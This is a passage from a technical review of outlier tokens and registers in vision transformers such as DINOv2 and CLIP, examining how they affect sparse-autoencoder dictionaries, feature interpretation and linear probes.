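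Chen and colleagues compare this with an earlier method, Denoising Vision Transformers (DVT). DVT fits a small network to each image to separate its content from artifacts, which it assumes to be tied to fixed positions. The averaging is about a hundred times faster and needs no such assumption. On ADE20k, the two methods performed about equally for DINOv2, but for two variants of CLIP only the newer one helped:

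| Model | Original mIoU | DVT | Self-distilled registers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 48.7 |
| OpenCLIP | 37.7 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| DFN-CLIP | 36.8 | 35.8 | 39.2 |

Chen and colleagues also report that the artifacts in OpenCLIP and OpenAI's original CLIP have lower norms than the patches around them, whereas other researchers found high-norm outliers in OpenCLIP. The results may differ because the researchers examined different kinds of vectors. For CLIP, Chen and colleagues by default use the values from the last attention layer, and Darcet and colleagues found that the projection that computes these values in OpenCLIP filters out the outliers.

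Distillation evens out the token norms at the output, but the loss doesn't apply to any earlier layer, and most of those layers keep their old weights. The data for a middle-layer dictionary may therefore still contain outliers, so the token norms at that layer need to be measured again after distillation.

### Where registers help and what they leave unsolved

In their reassessment, Baxevanakis and colleagues could test registers only on DINOv2, because no other model family in the study had a public version with registers. With registers, ImageNet accuracy rose slightly at every model size, by 0.50 percentage points for small, 0.38 for base, 0.68 for large and 0.39 for giant.

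The small and base models have no outliers at the output, yet their accuracy improved about as much with registers as the giant model's did. Better accuracy is therefore poor evidence that registers have removed outliers. The gains may come from the extra room for computation or from differences between training runs.

The case for registers is weaker in hierarchical models. In Swin-S, a linear probe reconstructed pixels slightly better from high-norm tokens than from others, so those tokens still hold image information, and moving their norms elsewhere could remove it. Baxevanakis and colleagues conclude that any remedy has to take the architecture into account. Even in an ordinary vision transformer, the small DeiT-III model that Bach and colleagues studied, registers only partly reduced the high norms.

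DINOv3 shows that patch features can degrade even when their norms are stable. Siméoni and colleagues gave its 7-billion-parameter model four registers, and patch norms stayed steady throughout training. Segmentation still got worse after about 200,000 of the million training steps, while classification kept improving. The patch features became more similar to the CLS token, and those of unrelated patches became more similar to each other.

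Their remedy, *Gram anchoring*, compares the model with an earlier checkpoint whose patches still described their own locations well. For an image with $P$ patches, let $X_S$ be the matrix of the current model's patch vectors, each scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ the same matrix for the earlier checkpoint. The added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}}=\left\lVert X_SX_S^{\top}-X_GX_G^{\top}\right\rVert_F^2 ,$$

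the sum of squared differences between the two models' tables of cosine similarities. Siméoni and colleagues switched it on after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000.

This loss and the registers deal with separate problems. The loss doesn't depend on the norms of the patch vectors, because it scales every vector to length 1. It also doesn't fix their directions, because rotating all the vectors together leaves every similarity unchanged. A dictionary trained on a checkpoint from before the anchoring may therefore fit the final model badly, even if the two models' similarity maps look alike.

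Shi and colleagues also think that registers treat a symptom. They tested how often the patch most similar to the CLS token lies on the object. Registers lowered OpenCLIP's score from 39.8% to 37.6% and had a similar effect on a label-trained model. Their alternative changes how the model forms its image summary during pretraining. For each coordinate, the model averages only the $K$ patches whose values there change least when a filter smooths each patch's vector across its coordinates. This removed the high norms and raised the score to 50.1% for CLIP, 55.1% for the label-trained model and 69.7% for DINO.

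Most of the improvement probably comes from being selective about patches at all, rather than from the filter. The order of a vector's coordinates has no natural meaning before training, so it's unclear why smoothness along that order should mark an object. In an ablation on a text-trained model, taking the maximum over all patches raised segmentation on VOC from 10.7 to 71.9 mIoU, while the full method reached 75.9. The filtered version also classified more accurately than the maximum, at 56.2% compared with 53.1%.

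### What a repaired model offers a dictionary

After a successful repair, the patches have similar norms, so none of them dominates the loss or the BatchTopK ranking. But the long tokens may still be in the pool under another name. Take the invented image again, and suppose that its six outliers return to a norm of 50 while each register has a norm of 500. Leaving out the CLS token, the shares are:

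| Tokens used for training | Long tokens' share of total squared norm |
| --- | --- |
| Original model, all 256 patches | 71% |
| 256 patches and four trained registers | 61% |
| 256 patches and one test-time register | 28% |
| 256 patches, registers left out | 0% |

Registers help mainly because their positions are known, so a researcher can exclude them or train a separate dictionary on them without choosing a norm cutoff. Retraining the vision model with registers gains little if the researcher then trains one dictionary on every token, registers included. With an attention bias instead, there are no register tokens to exclude.

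A repaired model also produces complete feature maps. Dropping outliers from an unrepaired model leaves gaps in about 2% of the image, where a repaired model has tokens that may describe their own patches. Darcet and colleagues' probes suggest that the remaining 98% changes little. If a researcher can accept the gaps, filtering by norm may give a dictionary of much the same quality with almost no extra work.

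Registers don't remove outlier dimensions, so centring is still needed. Simon and colleagues found dead features in early layers of DINOv3 even though the model has registers.

Darcet, Jiang, Wang, Chen, Baxevanakis, Shi, Siméoni and their colleagues did not train dictionaries, so their work provides no direct evidence of how a repair affects dictionary quality. The cleanest comparison would use test-time registers, because the original and edited models have the same weights and differ only in the edit. Researchers could train three dictionaries with identical settings on the same late layer of DINOv2-L: the first on all patches from the original model, the second on those patches without the outliers, and the third on all patches from the edited model. Comparing the second and third on ordinary patches would show whether the edit does more than filtering out the outliers. DINOv2 and its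 released version with trained registers are less suitable for this comparison because they come from separate training runs.

### When to change the model

A dictionary trained on an altered model describes that model rather than the original. If the choice of model is open, for example when building a searchable set of visual features, a version with trained registers is the natural choice, because the dictionary then describes the model people will use. If the aim is to explain a particular model already in use without registers, correcting the autoencoder or its training data is safer.

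Adding test-time registers to DINOv2-L changes nothing in the first 12 layers, so a dictionary for one of those layers is valid for both versions. For later layers, one can run the dictionary on ordinary patches of the unedited model and check whether FVE and feature strengths match their values on the edited model. Fine-tuning and distillation change the weights, and distillation changes even the patch embedding, so any layer may differ.

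Even a small edit can change what the model does. Misleading text in photographs caused CLIP to name the wrong object in 50.5% of cases. When Jiang and colleagues moved outliers onto the text, the outliers overwrote it and the rate fell to 7.5%. Moving outliers away from a patch instead preserves content that the original model would have discarded. A dictionary feature for cloud texture might then fire on a patch of sky. This would be correct for the edited model, but in the original model the patch may hold no trace of the cloud.

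## Interpreting a dictionary learned from several kinds of token

The usual way to interpret a feature, whether its dictionary comes from an original model or a repaired one, is to find the patches where it fires most strongly and describe what they have in common. This assumes that a feature describes the place where it fires. But CLS and register tokens have no place in the image, and an outlier token may encode something other than the content of its patch. Feature strengths also tend to grow with a token's norm, so if a feature fires on both ordinary patches and outliers, its strongest examples may all be outliers.

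Before naming a feature, it is worth checking how often it fires on each type of token, at each position and at each norm, and whether it still fires on the same content when the crop shifts.

### Firing by token type and position

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2-B with four registers. The training data combined all 261 tokens from each image: 256 patches, four registers and the CLS token. BatchTopK kept an average of eight features per token, and the dictionary explained more than 88% of the variance.

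To see where each feature fires, they averaged its strength at every token position over 1.4 million images. They call the result the feature's *footprint* and use entropy to measure how concentrated it is. If $z_{n,t,i}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at position $t$ in image $n$, then

$$\omega_{i,t}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_{n,t,i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_t p_{i,t}\ln p_{i,t},\qquad p_{i,t}=\frac{\omega_{i,t}}{\sum_s \omega_{i,s}}.$$

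The entropy is 0 if the feature fires at a single position, and $\ln 261 \approx 5.56$ if it fires equally at all 261 positions. A feature that fires equally on the four registers has an entropy of 1.39, and one that fires equally across the left half of the patch grid has an entropy of 4.85.

Most features had high entropy. Among the rest, some fired only in one part of the grid, such as the left or the bottom. One feature fired only on the CLS token, and hundreds fired only on registers. The CLS feature was active in every image and seems to mark the token's identity, since it is closely related to the CLS position embedding. The register features were far more varied and responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting style, motion blur or wide-angle lens distortion.

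The contrast between one CLS feature and hundreds of register features may partly come from the dictionary rather than from DINOv2. Each image adds four registers to the training pool but only one CLS token. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) also trained a 16,000-feature dictionary on all tokens of DINOv2-B with four registers. Its reconstruction error was highest on CLS and about the same on all other tokens. If the larger dictionary behind this contrast has the same weakness, it may lack features for much of what the CLS token holds. Concluding that CLS has almost no features of its own would require measuring that dictionary's error on CLS separately.

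To make features reproducible, both dictionaries require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one. Without this constraint, a feature may not reappear in another training run, and so may not be worth naming. Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,000 features on DINOv2 several times with different random seeds and matched the features between runs. The average cosine similarity between matched features was 0.54 for ordinary TopK and 0.93 with a slightly relaxed version of the constraint, while the variance explained was almost the same (89.5% and 89.3%). They say that, as a first approximation, about half of the TopK features reappear when the seed changes. The same average could also arise if every feature had a mediocre match, so anyone who wants to name a feature has to check it individually. In one TopK run, the second most important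 feature for the class "rabbit" had a best match of only 0.58 in another run.

The footprint can mislead when norms differ, because it averages strengths rather than counting how often a feature fires, so a few high-norm tokens can dominate it. If a feature fires on every patch with strength 1 and on every register with strength 50, the registers account for 44% of its footprint. Its entropy is 4.41, lower than that of the left-half feature, even though the feature fires on the whole image. Measuring the share of images in which the feature fires at each position avoids this problem.

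Counting still doesn't identify features that fire only on outlier patches. Outliers change position from image to image, so the footprint of such a feature can spread over the whole grid. If the spread is even, its entropy is $\ln 256 \approx 5.55$, almost the maximum. Fel, Wang and colleagues studied a model with registers, where this should rarely matter. In a model without registers, one has to split the patches into groups by norm and compute the feature's firing rate in each group.

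### Features that fire away from their object

Fel, Wang and colleagues estimated how much each feature matters for classification by multiplying its average strength by its alignment with the weights of a linear classifier. For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the top three features fired across much of the image but not on the animal. Most people would name such a feature "background" from a map of where it fires.

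The researchers tested this reading with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the feature responds. For each location, RISE averages the feature's activation over the masked copies in which that location stays visible. A high average means that the feature depends on that location. Using 8,000 masked copies per explanation, they found that the feature depended most on the animal, even though it doesn't fire there. Removing the animal from the image also stopped the feature from firing. Fel, Wang and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" features. One of them could fairly be described as "not a rabbit, in an image that contains a rabbit".

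They suggest that spreading evidence for a class over the background helps when something hides part of the object, because the classifier averages all patches. The masking test shows what the feature depends on, but not whether it helps the model. Outlier patches are an unlikely explanation, since the model has registers. The finding fits Shi and colleagues' evidence that background patches with ordinary norms can carry information about the whole image.

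### Shifted crops

Ro and colleagues developed a test that takes less compute to check whether a feature is tied to a position in the patch grid. They enlarge an image slightly and cut two crops from opposite corners, with the second crop one patch further right and one patch lower. On a 14 × 14 grid, the crops share 13 × 13 patches with identical pixels. Only the position embeddings of those patches and the content around the edges differ.

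Even this small change moves the outliers. Ro and colleagues compared the CLS token's attention to the shared patches in the two crops, separately for outliers and ordinary patches. They used the *earth mover's distance* (EMD), which is the average distance attention must be moved to turn one map into the other. Across three CLIP models and one model each from DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP2, the distance was 0.4 to 3.8 patch widths for ordinary patches and 4.4 to 7.2 for outliers. A patch's own content therefore doesn't determine whether it becomes an outlier.

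The *Contextual Dependency Score* (CDS) applies the same comparison to a single feature $j$:

$$\mathrm{CDS}_j=\frac{1}{K\,D}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\,M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big),\qquad D=(p-s)\sqrt{2}.$$

The sum runs over the $K = 5$ images on which the feature fires most strongly. $M_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{j,2}^{(m)}$ are the feature's activation maps on the shared patches of the two crops, each rescaled to sum to 1. Dividing by $D$, roughly the diagonal of the shared area, makes scores comparable across grids of different sizes. $p$ is the number of patches along one side and $s$ is the shift, normally 1. On a 14 × 14 grid, $D$ is 18.4, so a feature that jumps five patches scores 0.27, and one that stays on the same dog's ear scores 0.

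In all three CLIP models, most features formed a large group with low scores, and there were smaller peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues set a cutoff between the large group and the smaller peaks. It was 0.14 (about 2.6 patch widths) for CLIP-B/16, 0.20 (about 4.2) for CLIP-L/14, and 0.13 (about 4.2) for CLIP-L/14-336px, a version for larger images. Features above the cutoff made up 29%, 15% and 32% of the three dictionaries, respectively.

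Ro and colleagues interpret low scores as local information and high scores as global information. A high score shows that a feature depends on more than the patch where it fires, but a low score is weaker evidence that a feature is local. A feature for night scenes that fires evenly on every patch scores 0, because both of its maps are uniform. An Elsewhere feature that fires around the same rabbit in both crops also scores close to 0, even though it depends on a distant object.

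Features tied to grid position can also be mistaken for local ones. A feature that always fires at the centre of the grid moves relative to the content by the size of the shift. On a 14 × 14 grid, a one-patch shift gives it a score of 1/13, or 0.08, well below the cutoff of 0.14. A four-patch shift would raise its score to 4/10, while a feature that follows content would stay near 0. Running the test with two different shifts distinguishes position features from content features with little extra work.

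### Outliers and high-scoring features

The two groups of features fire on different tokens. The table shows the average activation of each group on ordinary patches and on outliers.

| CLIP model | High-scoring group, ordinary patches | Low-scoring group, ordinary patches | High-scoring group, outliers | Low-scoring group, outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B/16 | 1.7 | 31.5 | 83.5 | 10.4 |
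| L/14 | 2.7 | 52.4 | 171.6 | 25.4 |
| L/14-336px | 8.9 | 50.9 | 173.7 | 89.3 |

Outliers' larger norms inflate their activation values, so shares are easier to compare. If the figures are totals for each group, high-scoring features in the first two models account for 5% of the activation on ordinary patches and nearly 90% on outliers. In CLIP-L/14-336px, they account for 15% and 66%. Larger norms alone can't explain this difference, because they would raise the values for both groups of features, but the low-scoring group is weaker on outliers in two of the three models.

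Ro and colleagues also made this comparison across the full range of norms in DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP2. For each patch, they averaged the scores of its active features, weighted by strength, so multiplying all the strengths by the same factor does not change the average. The average rose sharply at the highest norms in all three models.

But these results don't show that high-scoring features contain global information. Outliers move to different patches when the crop shifts, so a feature that only marks a token as an outlier would move with them and get a high score. Ro and colleagues' maps don't rule this out. When they removed the high-scoring features from CLIP-B/16 and CLIP-L/14, the outliers' large norms mostly disappeared, which we would also expect if those features only made the norms large.

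### Removing groups of features

To find out what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted one group's part of the reconstruction from every patch, normalized the result and trained linear probes on it. They averaged all patches into one vector for ImageNet classification but kept them separate for ADE20K segmentation and NYUd depth estimation. In the depth test, the probe also received an unmodified copy of the CLS token with each patch.

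| CLIP model | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K, mIoU | NYUd depth error (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B/16 | None | 74.8 | 25.9 | 0.884 |
| B/16 | High-scoring | 75.5 | 26.0 | 0.862 |
| B/16 | Low-scoring | 64.9 | 11.7 | 0.948 |
| L/14 | None | 80.8 | 26.7 | 0.803 |
| L/14 | High-scoring | 81.3 | 26.4 | 0.799 |
| L/14 | Low-scoring | 78.3 | 13.9 | 0.888 |
| L/14-336px | None | 80.7 | 24.9 | 0.806 |
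| L/14-336px | High-scoring | 82.1 | 24.0 | 0.789 |
| L/14-336px | Low-scoring | 82.9 | 15.5 | 0.883 |

Removing the low-scoring features cut segmentation quality by roughly half or more in the first two models and by 38% in the third. This fits the idea that these features hold local content, but they also supply 85 to 95% of the activation on ordinary patches, so the drop could reflect how much was removed. A fairer control would remove a random set of features with the same total activation.

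Removing the high-scoring features never lowered classification accuracy. If they held information about the whole image that was missing elsewhere, accuracy should have fallen. Ro and colleagues suggest that the information may still be useful but harder for a linear classifier to use when mixed with local features. The gains of 0.5 to 1.4 points are small, and each accuracy is the best of five training runs on the validation set, so the safest conclusion is that removal does no harm.

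CLIP-L/14-336px is the exception, because removing the low-scoring features raised its accuracy by 2.2 points. Ro and colleagues conclude that its high-scoring features separate the classes very well. However, subtracting one group of features from the original token leaves both the other group and everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which was 10 to 18% of the variance in the three CLIP models. That unreconstructed part could contain information about the class. Removing both groups and training a probe on what remains would test this.

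The same model is also unusual in that many of its background patches have raised norms. Its outliers share low-scoring features with these patches, so they keep fairly high norms after the high-scoring features are removed. A cutoff on the score separates the two kinds of token less cleanly in this model.

The results on other vision transformers mostly agree. In DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP2, removing high-scoring features improved classification at all three sizes tested. Removing low-scoring features reduced it, though by less in larger models. Removing low-scoring features also reduced segmentation in the base models, from 25.3 to 15.5 mIoU for DINOv2 and from 26.5 to 8.4 for DeiT3.

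Ro and colleagues' dictionaries reconstruct outliers with few features. In CLIP-B/16, an outlier used 13 on average, compared with about 30 for all tokens, and its reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the original. So after training, outliers need not take many places under BatchTopK, although random directions would suggest that they do. One would expect outliers to need so few features if most of their length lies along one shared direction.

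A reconstruction can have a high cosine similarity to the original token and still miss the part that varies between images. In DINOv2-G, the similarity was 0.999 on outliers. For a token with a norm of 434, the average that Wang, Zhang and Salzmann measured, this leaves an error with a norm of about 19. Two such tokens from different images may differ by only about 42, so the dictionary could miss much of what distinguishes them. A list of an outlier's features may therefore be less complete than the reconstruction score suggests.

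### Separate dictionaries for registers and outliers

Varma and colleagues, in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, instead trained separate dictionaries on registers and outliers. The registers came from layer 8 of DINOv2-small with registers, and the outliers came from the same layer of the original model. They then removed the five most active features, decoded what was left, put the result back into the vision model and measured how much the cosine similarity of its patch representations fell. They repeated this with the five least active features.

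| Dictionary | Drop after removing the top five | Drop after removing the bottom five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| Outliers | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, original model | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, model with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

Varma and colleagues conclude that register features are about 150 times as important as outlier features for keeping the model's representation stable. Several details of the experiment weaken this comparison.

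The "outliers" are the 2.37% of patches with the highest norms, a cutoff that selects patches whether or not any are true outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no outliers at the output of DINOv2-small, and it would take a histogram of patch norms at layer 8 to show whether that layer has any. If the selected patches are ordinary ones with slightly higher norms, it is unsurprising that changing them has little effect.

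The two dictionaries also belong to different vision models. With the all-token dictionaries, the drop was 12 times as large in the model with registers as in the original, so the model with registers is more sensitive to this kind of edit in general. The register drop is about 6 times the all-token drop in the same model, and the outlier drop is about half the all-token drop in the original model. Adjusting for this difference between the models reduces the ratio of the register drop to the outlier drop from 155 to about 13.

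The register drop is also nearly the same whether the top five or the bottom five features are removed. According to the paper's training figures, the dictionaries use TopK with six features per token, although its method section gives an L1 penalty. With six active features, any two sets of five share at least four, so the results should be similar. If the bottom five include features that were not firing, setting them to zero changes little or nothing, and the 47% drop must come mostly from something other than their removal.

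Reconstruction error is the likely source in that case. On registers and outliers alone, the dictionaries' reconstructions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the original tokens, an angle of about 51 degrees. Even with its length adjusted perfectly, such a reconstruction misses 60% of the token's squared norm. Decoding a register without removing any feature might therefore change the patches almost as much. The experiment needs that control. Alternatively, one can keep the error in place by subtracting only the chosen set of features $S$ from the original token:

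$$x' = x-\sum_{i\in S} z_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$. Ro and colleagues removed their groups in this way.

Reconstruction error alone doesn't explain the whole contrast, because the outlier dictionary reconstructs its tokens about as badly and the drop there is only 0.31%. Damage to the registers must also spread to the patches. When Varma and colleagues replaced one register with its mean, the similarity fell by about 0.01. When they replaced a second, it fell by about 0.50. They infer that the model can lose one of its four registers without this failure, but that losing more brings outlier-like signals back into the attention maps. After the failure, the same five features became the most active whatever the image showed.

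This explanation accounts for the similar results with the top and bottom five, and it implies that the large drop reflects the loss of the registers rather than the meaning of particular features. Varma and colleagues make the same point. The explanation fits less well with Sun, Chen and colleagues' finding that the largest DINOv2 model classifies just as well with averaged registers. Both could be true, since one experiment measured patch similarity in a small model and the other measured classification in a giant one. Measuring both in the same model would show whether patches can change that much without affecting the classifier.

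### What outliers and registers hold

Varma and colleagues also disagree with Darcet and Ro about the content of outliers. They call outliers "texture sinks" because Gemma 3, a vision-language model, mostly described their outlier features as backgrounds and textures. Gemma based each description on the patches where the feature fired most strongly. But outliers usually sit on plain background, so this method would produce descriptions of background even if the tokens held information about the whole image. Varma and colleagues found similar groupings after projecting the activations into CLIP's representation space. This is some evidence that the result isn't specific to Gemma, but it doesn't show that the texture came from the patch itself.

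The evidence that outlier tokens store global content is also incomplete. Shifted crops show that a patch's surroundings influence whether it becomes an outlier, but not what its token then stores. A more direct test would paste different objects onto the same sky, and the same object onto different skies, keeping only cases where the same patch becomes an outlier. The activations of features that encode global content should change with the object, while those of texture features should change with the sky.

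High-norm tokens may also differ from one another. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that, in models that generate images directly as pixels, the registers with the highest norms had the lowest probe accuracy, while those with moderate norms held varied information about the image. Some moderate-norm registers attended to background such as jungle, and others to parts of a bird. A dictionary that treats all high-norm tokens as one group would mix the highest-norm registers with the moderate-norm ones.

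Studies also disagree about what registers encode. Fel, Wang and colleagues found scene properties in them, whereas Varma and colleagues found high-level object concepts. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) supports the first view. Adding registers to the average of all patches improved predictions of global properties such as an image's colour histogram, and a decoder trained on registers alone recovered the general appearance of the scene. Registers were less useful than CLS and patch tokens for identifying an image's class.

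Part of this disagreement may come from how the researchers selected features. Fel, Wang and colleagues used a dictionary shared by all tokens and looked at the features that fire only on registers. An object feature would usually be excluded from that group, even if it fires on registers, because it also fires on the object's patches. Varma and colleagues used a separate dictionary for registers, so object features can appear there. However, a register has no corresponding patch to describe, and a description based on whole ImageNet images would favour objects, because most of those images centre on one. Counting how often the object features of a shared dictionary also fire on registers would help settle the question.

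### Features that fire almost everywhere

A feature that fires on most tokens can be meaningful, so its lack of sparsity alone is not a reason to delete it. Fel, Wang and colleagues found three such features in DINOv2, all fairly weak. They indicate whether a token lies on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Position is relevant to every patch, so it makes sense for these features to fire across the whole dataset.

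The most detailed evidence that such features can be real comes from language models. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied *dense* features, defined as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the directions spanned by all dense features from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on the result, which learned almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other features, the new autoencoder learned dense features again. Dense features are therefore caused by the activations, not by chance events during training.

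Dense features also tend to come in opposite pairs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues measured this for feature $i$ by

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(w_i,w_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j),$$

where $w$ and $d$ are encoder and decoder directions. If both directions of two features are nearly opposite, both cosines are close to −1 and their product is close to 1. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a score above 0.9. Feature strengths can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. It is better to give such a pair one name, such as "horizontal position", than to interpret each half separately.

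Some dense features in Gemma tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Others affected how uncertain the model was about the next token. Removing one of these changed the uncertainty considerably, but much less with RMSNorm's scaling factor held fixed. The feature works partly by changing the token's norm, so a feature that tracks norm can have a function in the model.

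However, the retraining test can't identify every unwanted dense feature. An autoencoder trained on uncentred activations may use dense features to rebuild the mean, and removing their directions would make these vanish too. If a feature fires on every token with nearly the same strength, centring the activations and retraining is a better test. A position feature should survive centring because its strength varies across the image.

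### Putting the checks together

The table shows what the checks would find for five invented features on a 16 × 16 patch grid. The register feature comes from a model with registers, and the others come from a model without them.

| Feature | Footprint entropy | Firing rate on ordinary patches | Firing rate on outliers | CDS, shift of one patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog's ear | 5.4 | 0.5% | 0% | 0.01 |
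| Left half of the image | 4.9 | 50% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Outlier marker | 5.5 | 0% | 95% | 0.30 |
| Evening light, registers only | 1.4 | 0% | No outliers | No patch map |
| Outside a rabbit | 5.5 | 0.2% | 0% | 0.01 |

The outlier marker and the dog's-ear feature have similar footprint entropy, but their firing rates by norm clearly differ. The left-half feature has a low CDS at a shift of one patch, and its CDS would be higher at a larger shift. No column distinguishes the dog's-ear feature from the feature that fires outside a rabbit, so telling them apart requires masking.

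It makes sense to start with the checks that need the least computation. One pass over a sample of images gives the firing rates by type, position and norm for every feature. The shifted crops take ten runs of the vision model per feature, two for each of five images. Masking at the scale used by Fel, Wang and colleagues takes 8,000 runs for a single explanation, so it is worth doing only for features that people plan to rely on, such as those with the most weight in a classifier.

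Examples of a feature's activations are more useful when they include some from each token type and norm range, not only the strongest, and when they show the whole image with the firing location marked. If a feature fires on a patch of grass but depends on a rabbit beside it, a person who sees only the cropped patch cannot discover that dependence.

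## Linear probes when tokens differ in kind

A linear probe tests for one chosen label at a time, so it is a narrower test than a dictionary. Such probes are the main evidence for the claim that outlier patches lose local content and hold information about the whole image. But a probe's accuracy also depends on which tokens researchers train it on and how they average and scale those tokens.

### Probing one patch at a time

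Darcet and colleagues trained one linear model to predict a DINOv2 patch token's position in the image, and another to reconstruct the patch's pixels from the token. They compared the results for ordinary and outlier tokens.

| Measure | Ordinary patches | Outliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Position, average distance from the right answer | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Pixels, reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 |

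When the position probe mislocates an ordinary patch, its prediction is off by about 1.4 patches on average, usually landing on a near neighbour. When it mislocates an outlier, the average error is 6.6 patches, which is no better than always predicting the centre of a 16 × 16 grid. The pixel reconstruction result is stronger than it looks, because outliers mostly lie on plain background, which should be easy to reconstruct.

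To test for image class, Darcet and colleagues represented each image by one randomly chosen patch, either ordinary or an outlier, and trained a logistic regression classifier on it. These are five of their 14 datasets:

| Dataset | CLS token | Ordinary patch | Outlier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | 86.0% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 97.1% | 99.3% |
| Aircraft models | 87.3% | 17.1% | 79.1% |
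| Bird species | 91.3% | 18.6% | 84.9% |
| Car models | 91.5% | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The gap between outlier and ordinary patch tokens is largest when a single patch contains little information about the class. A random patch from a photograph of a car may show only road, yet a classifier can identify the car's model from a single outlier token almost as well as from the CLS token. In a separate test on aircraft, a transformer trained with one register had no outliers. A classifier trained on the register reached 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for outliers in the transformer without the register.

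The tests of local content may underestimate what outlier tokens hold, a problem the class test seems to avoid. Darcet and colleagues describe a single position probe for all patches, and about 98% of patches are ordinary. The probe gives each position $c$ a score $w_c\cdot x+b_c$. If all outliers share a long component $s$, it adds $w_c\cdot s$ to the score, which can favor the same position for every outlier, whatever else the token contains. A probe trained only on outliers could cancel this shift through its biases. Part of the drop in position accuracy, from 41.7% for ordinary patches to 22.8% for outliers, may therefore come from a poor fit rather than lost information, and training a separate probe on outliers would test this.

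### The reassessment on other architectures

Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the probes on six models, with the same top-2% cutoff as in their other tests.

| Model | Position, ordinary | Position, outliers | ImageNet class, ordinary | ImageNet class, outliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2-G | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
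| DINOv2-S | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| Swin-S | 19.4% | 13.4% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8% | 100% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

The class result replicates well. Outliers score 10 to 18 points higher than ordinary patches in the three ordinary vision transformers that have them. The gap is very small in DINOv2-S, which has no outliers. For DINOv2-G, outliers score almost the same as in the original study, but ordinary patches score 16 points lower, so the original may have understated the gap on ImageNet.

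The loss of position is clear only in DINOv2-G. Baxevanakis and colleagues list OpenCLIP-B as further support, but its outliers have higher accuracy than its ordinary patches, and they say they prefer accuracy as a measure. The average distance does support them, at 6.38 for outliers and 3.87 for ordinary patches, compared with 5.35 for guessing the centre. The pixel test agrees better with the original, with higher errors on outliers in every model except Swin-S.

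Accuracies are not comparable across rows because the grids differ in size. The errors listed for guessing the centre suggest grids of 1,369 positions for the DINOv2 models, 196 for OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, and 49 for PVT-b2.

That small grid may explain the perfect score on PVT-b2's outliers. Baxevanakis and colleagues credit the model's convolutions, which preserve spatial relationships, but ordinary tokens pass through the same convolutions and reach only 38%. With 49 tokens per image, the top 2% is about one token per image. If that token is always in the same corner, a probe can reach 100% by predicting that corner for every outlier. This would also explain why accuracy rose as the norm cutoff became stricter. Counting how often each position has an outlier would settle the question, but they don't report those counts. DINOv2's outliers are more common at the border, so the right baseline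 for them is also the accuracy from always guessing the most common outlier position, rather than chance over the whole grid.

They also trained ImageNet classifiers on combinations of tokens from DINOv2 models with four registers:

| Input to the classifier | Small | Base | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLS and patch average | 82.28% | 85.07% | 86.62% |
| CLS, patch average and registers | 82.12% | 84.92% | 86.74% |
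| Patch average and registers | 81.60% | 83.44% | 86.58% |

Adding the registers changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points, which suggests that they hold little class information that CLS and the patches lack. Baxevanakis and colleagues also take the last row as proof that registers hold global information, but showing this would require a comparison with a classifier trained on the patch average alone, which might do just as well. The aircraft test of a single register is better evidence for their claim.

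### Averaging patches into one vector

Many probes for whole-image labels use the average of all patch tokens. Take the invented image again, with six outliers of norm 500 and 250 ordinary patches of norm 50. Suppose that the outliers share one direction, as they nearly do in the DINOv2 model that Wang, Zhang and Salzmann measured. Suppose also that two ordinary patches have an average cosine of 0.1. The two groups then contribute vectors of length

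$$\frac{6\times 500}{256}\approx 11.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{50\sqrt{250+250\times 249\times 0.1}}{256}\approx 15.7$$

to the average. The ordinary patches partly cancel each other out and the outliers don't. If the two vectors are perpendicular, 2.3% of the patches supply 36% of the average's squared length.

A linear probe on averaged tokens can still work when some of them are outliers. If every image has six outliers, they add a constant to the average, and the probe's bias can offset it. If the number varies, the average moves along a single direction, and the probe can give that direction no weight. But the probe might use it instead. An image with more sky probably has more outliers, so a probe for outdoor scenes could partly rely on the number of outliers, and we would learn little about the ordinary patches from its accuracy.

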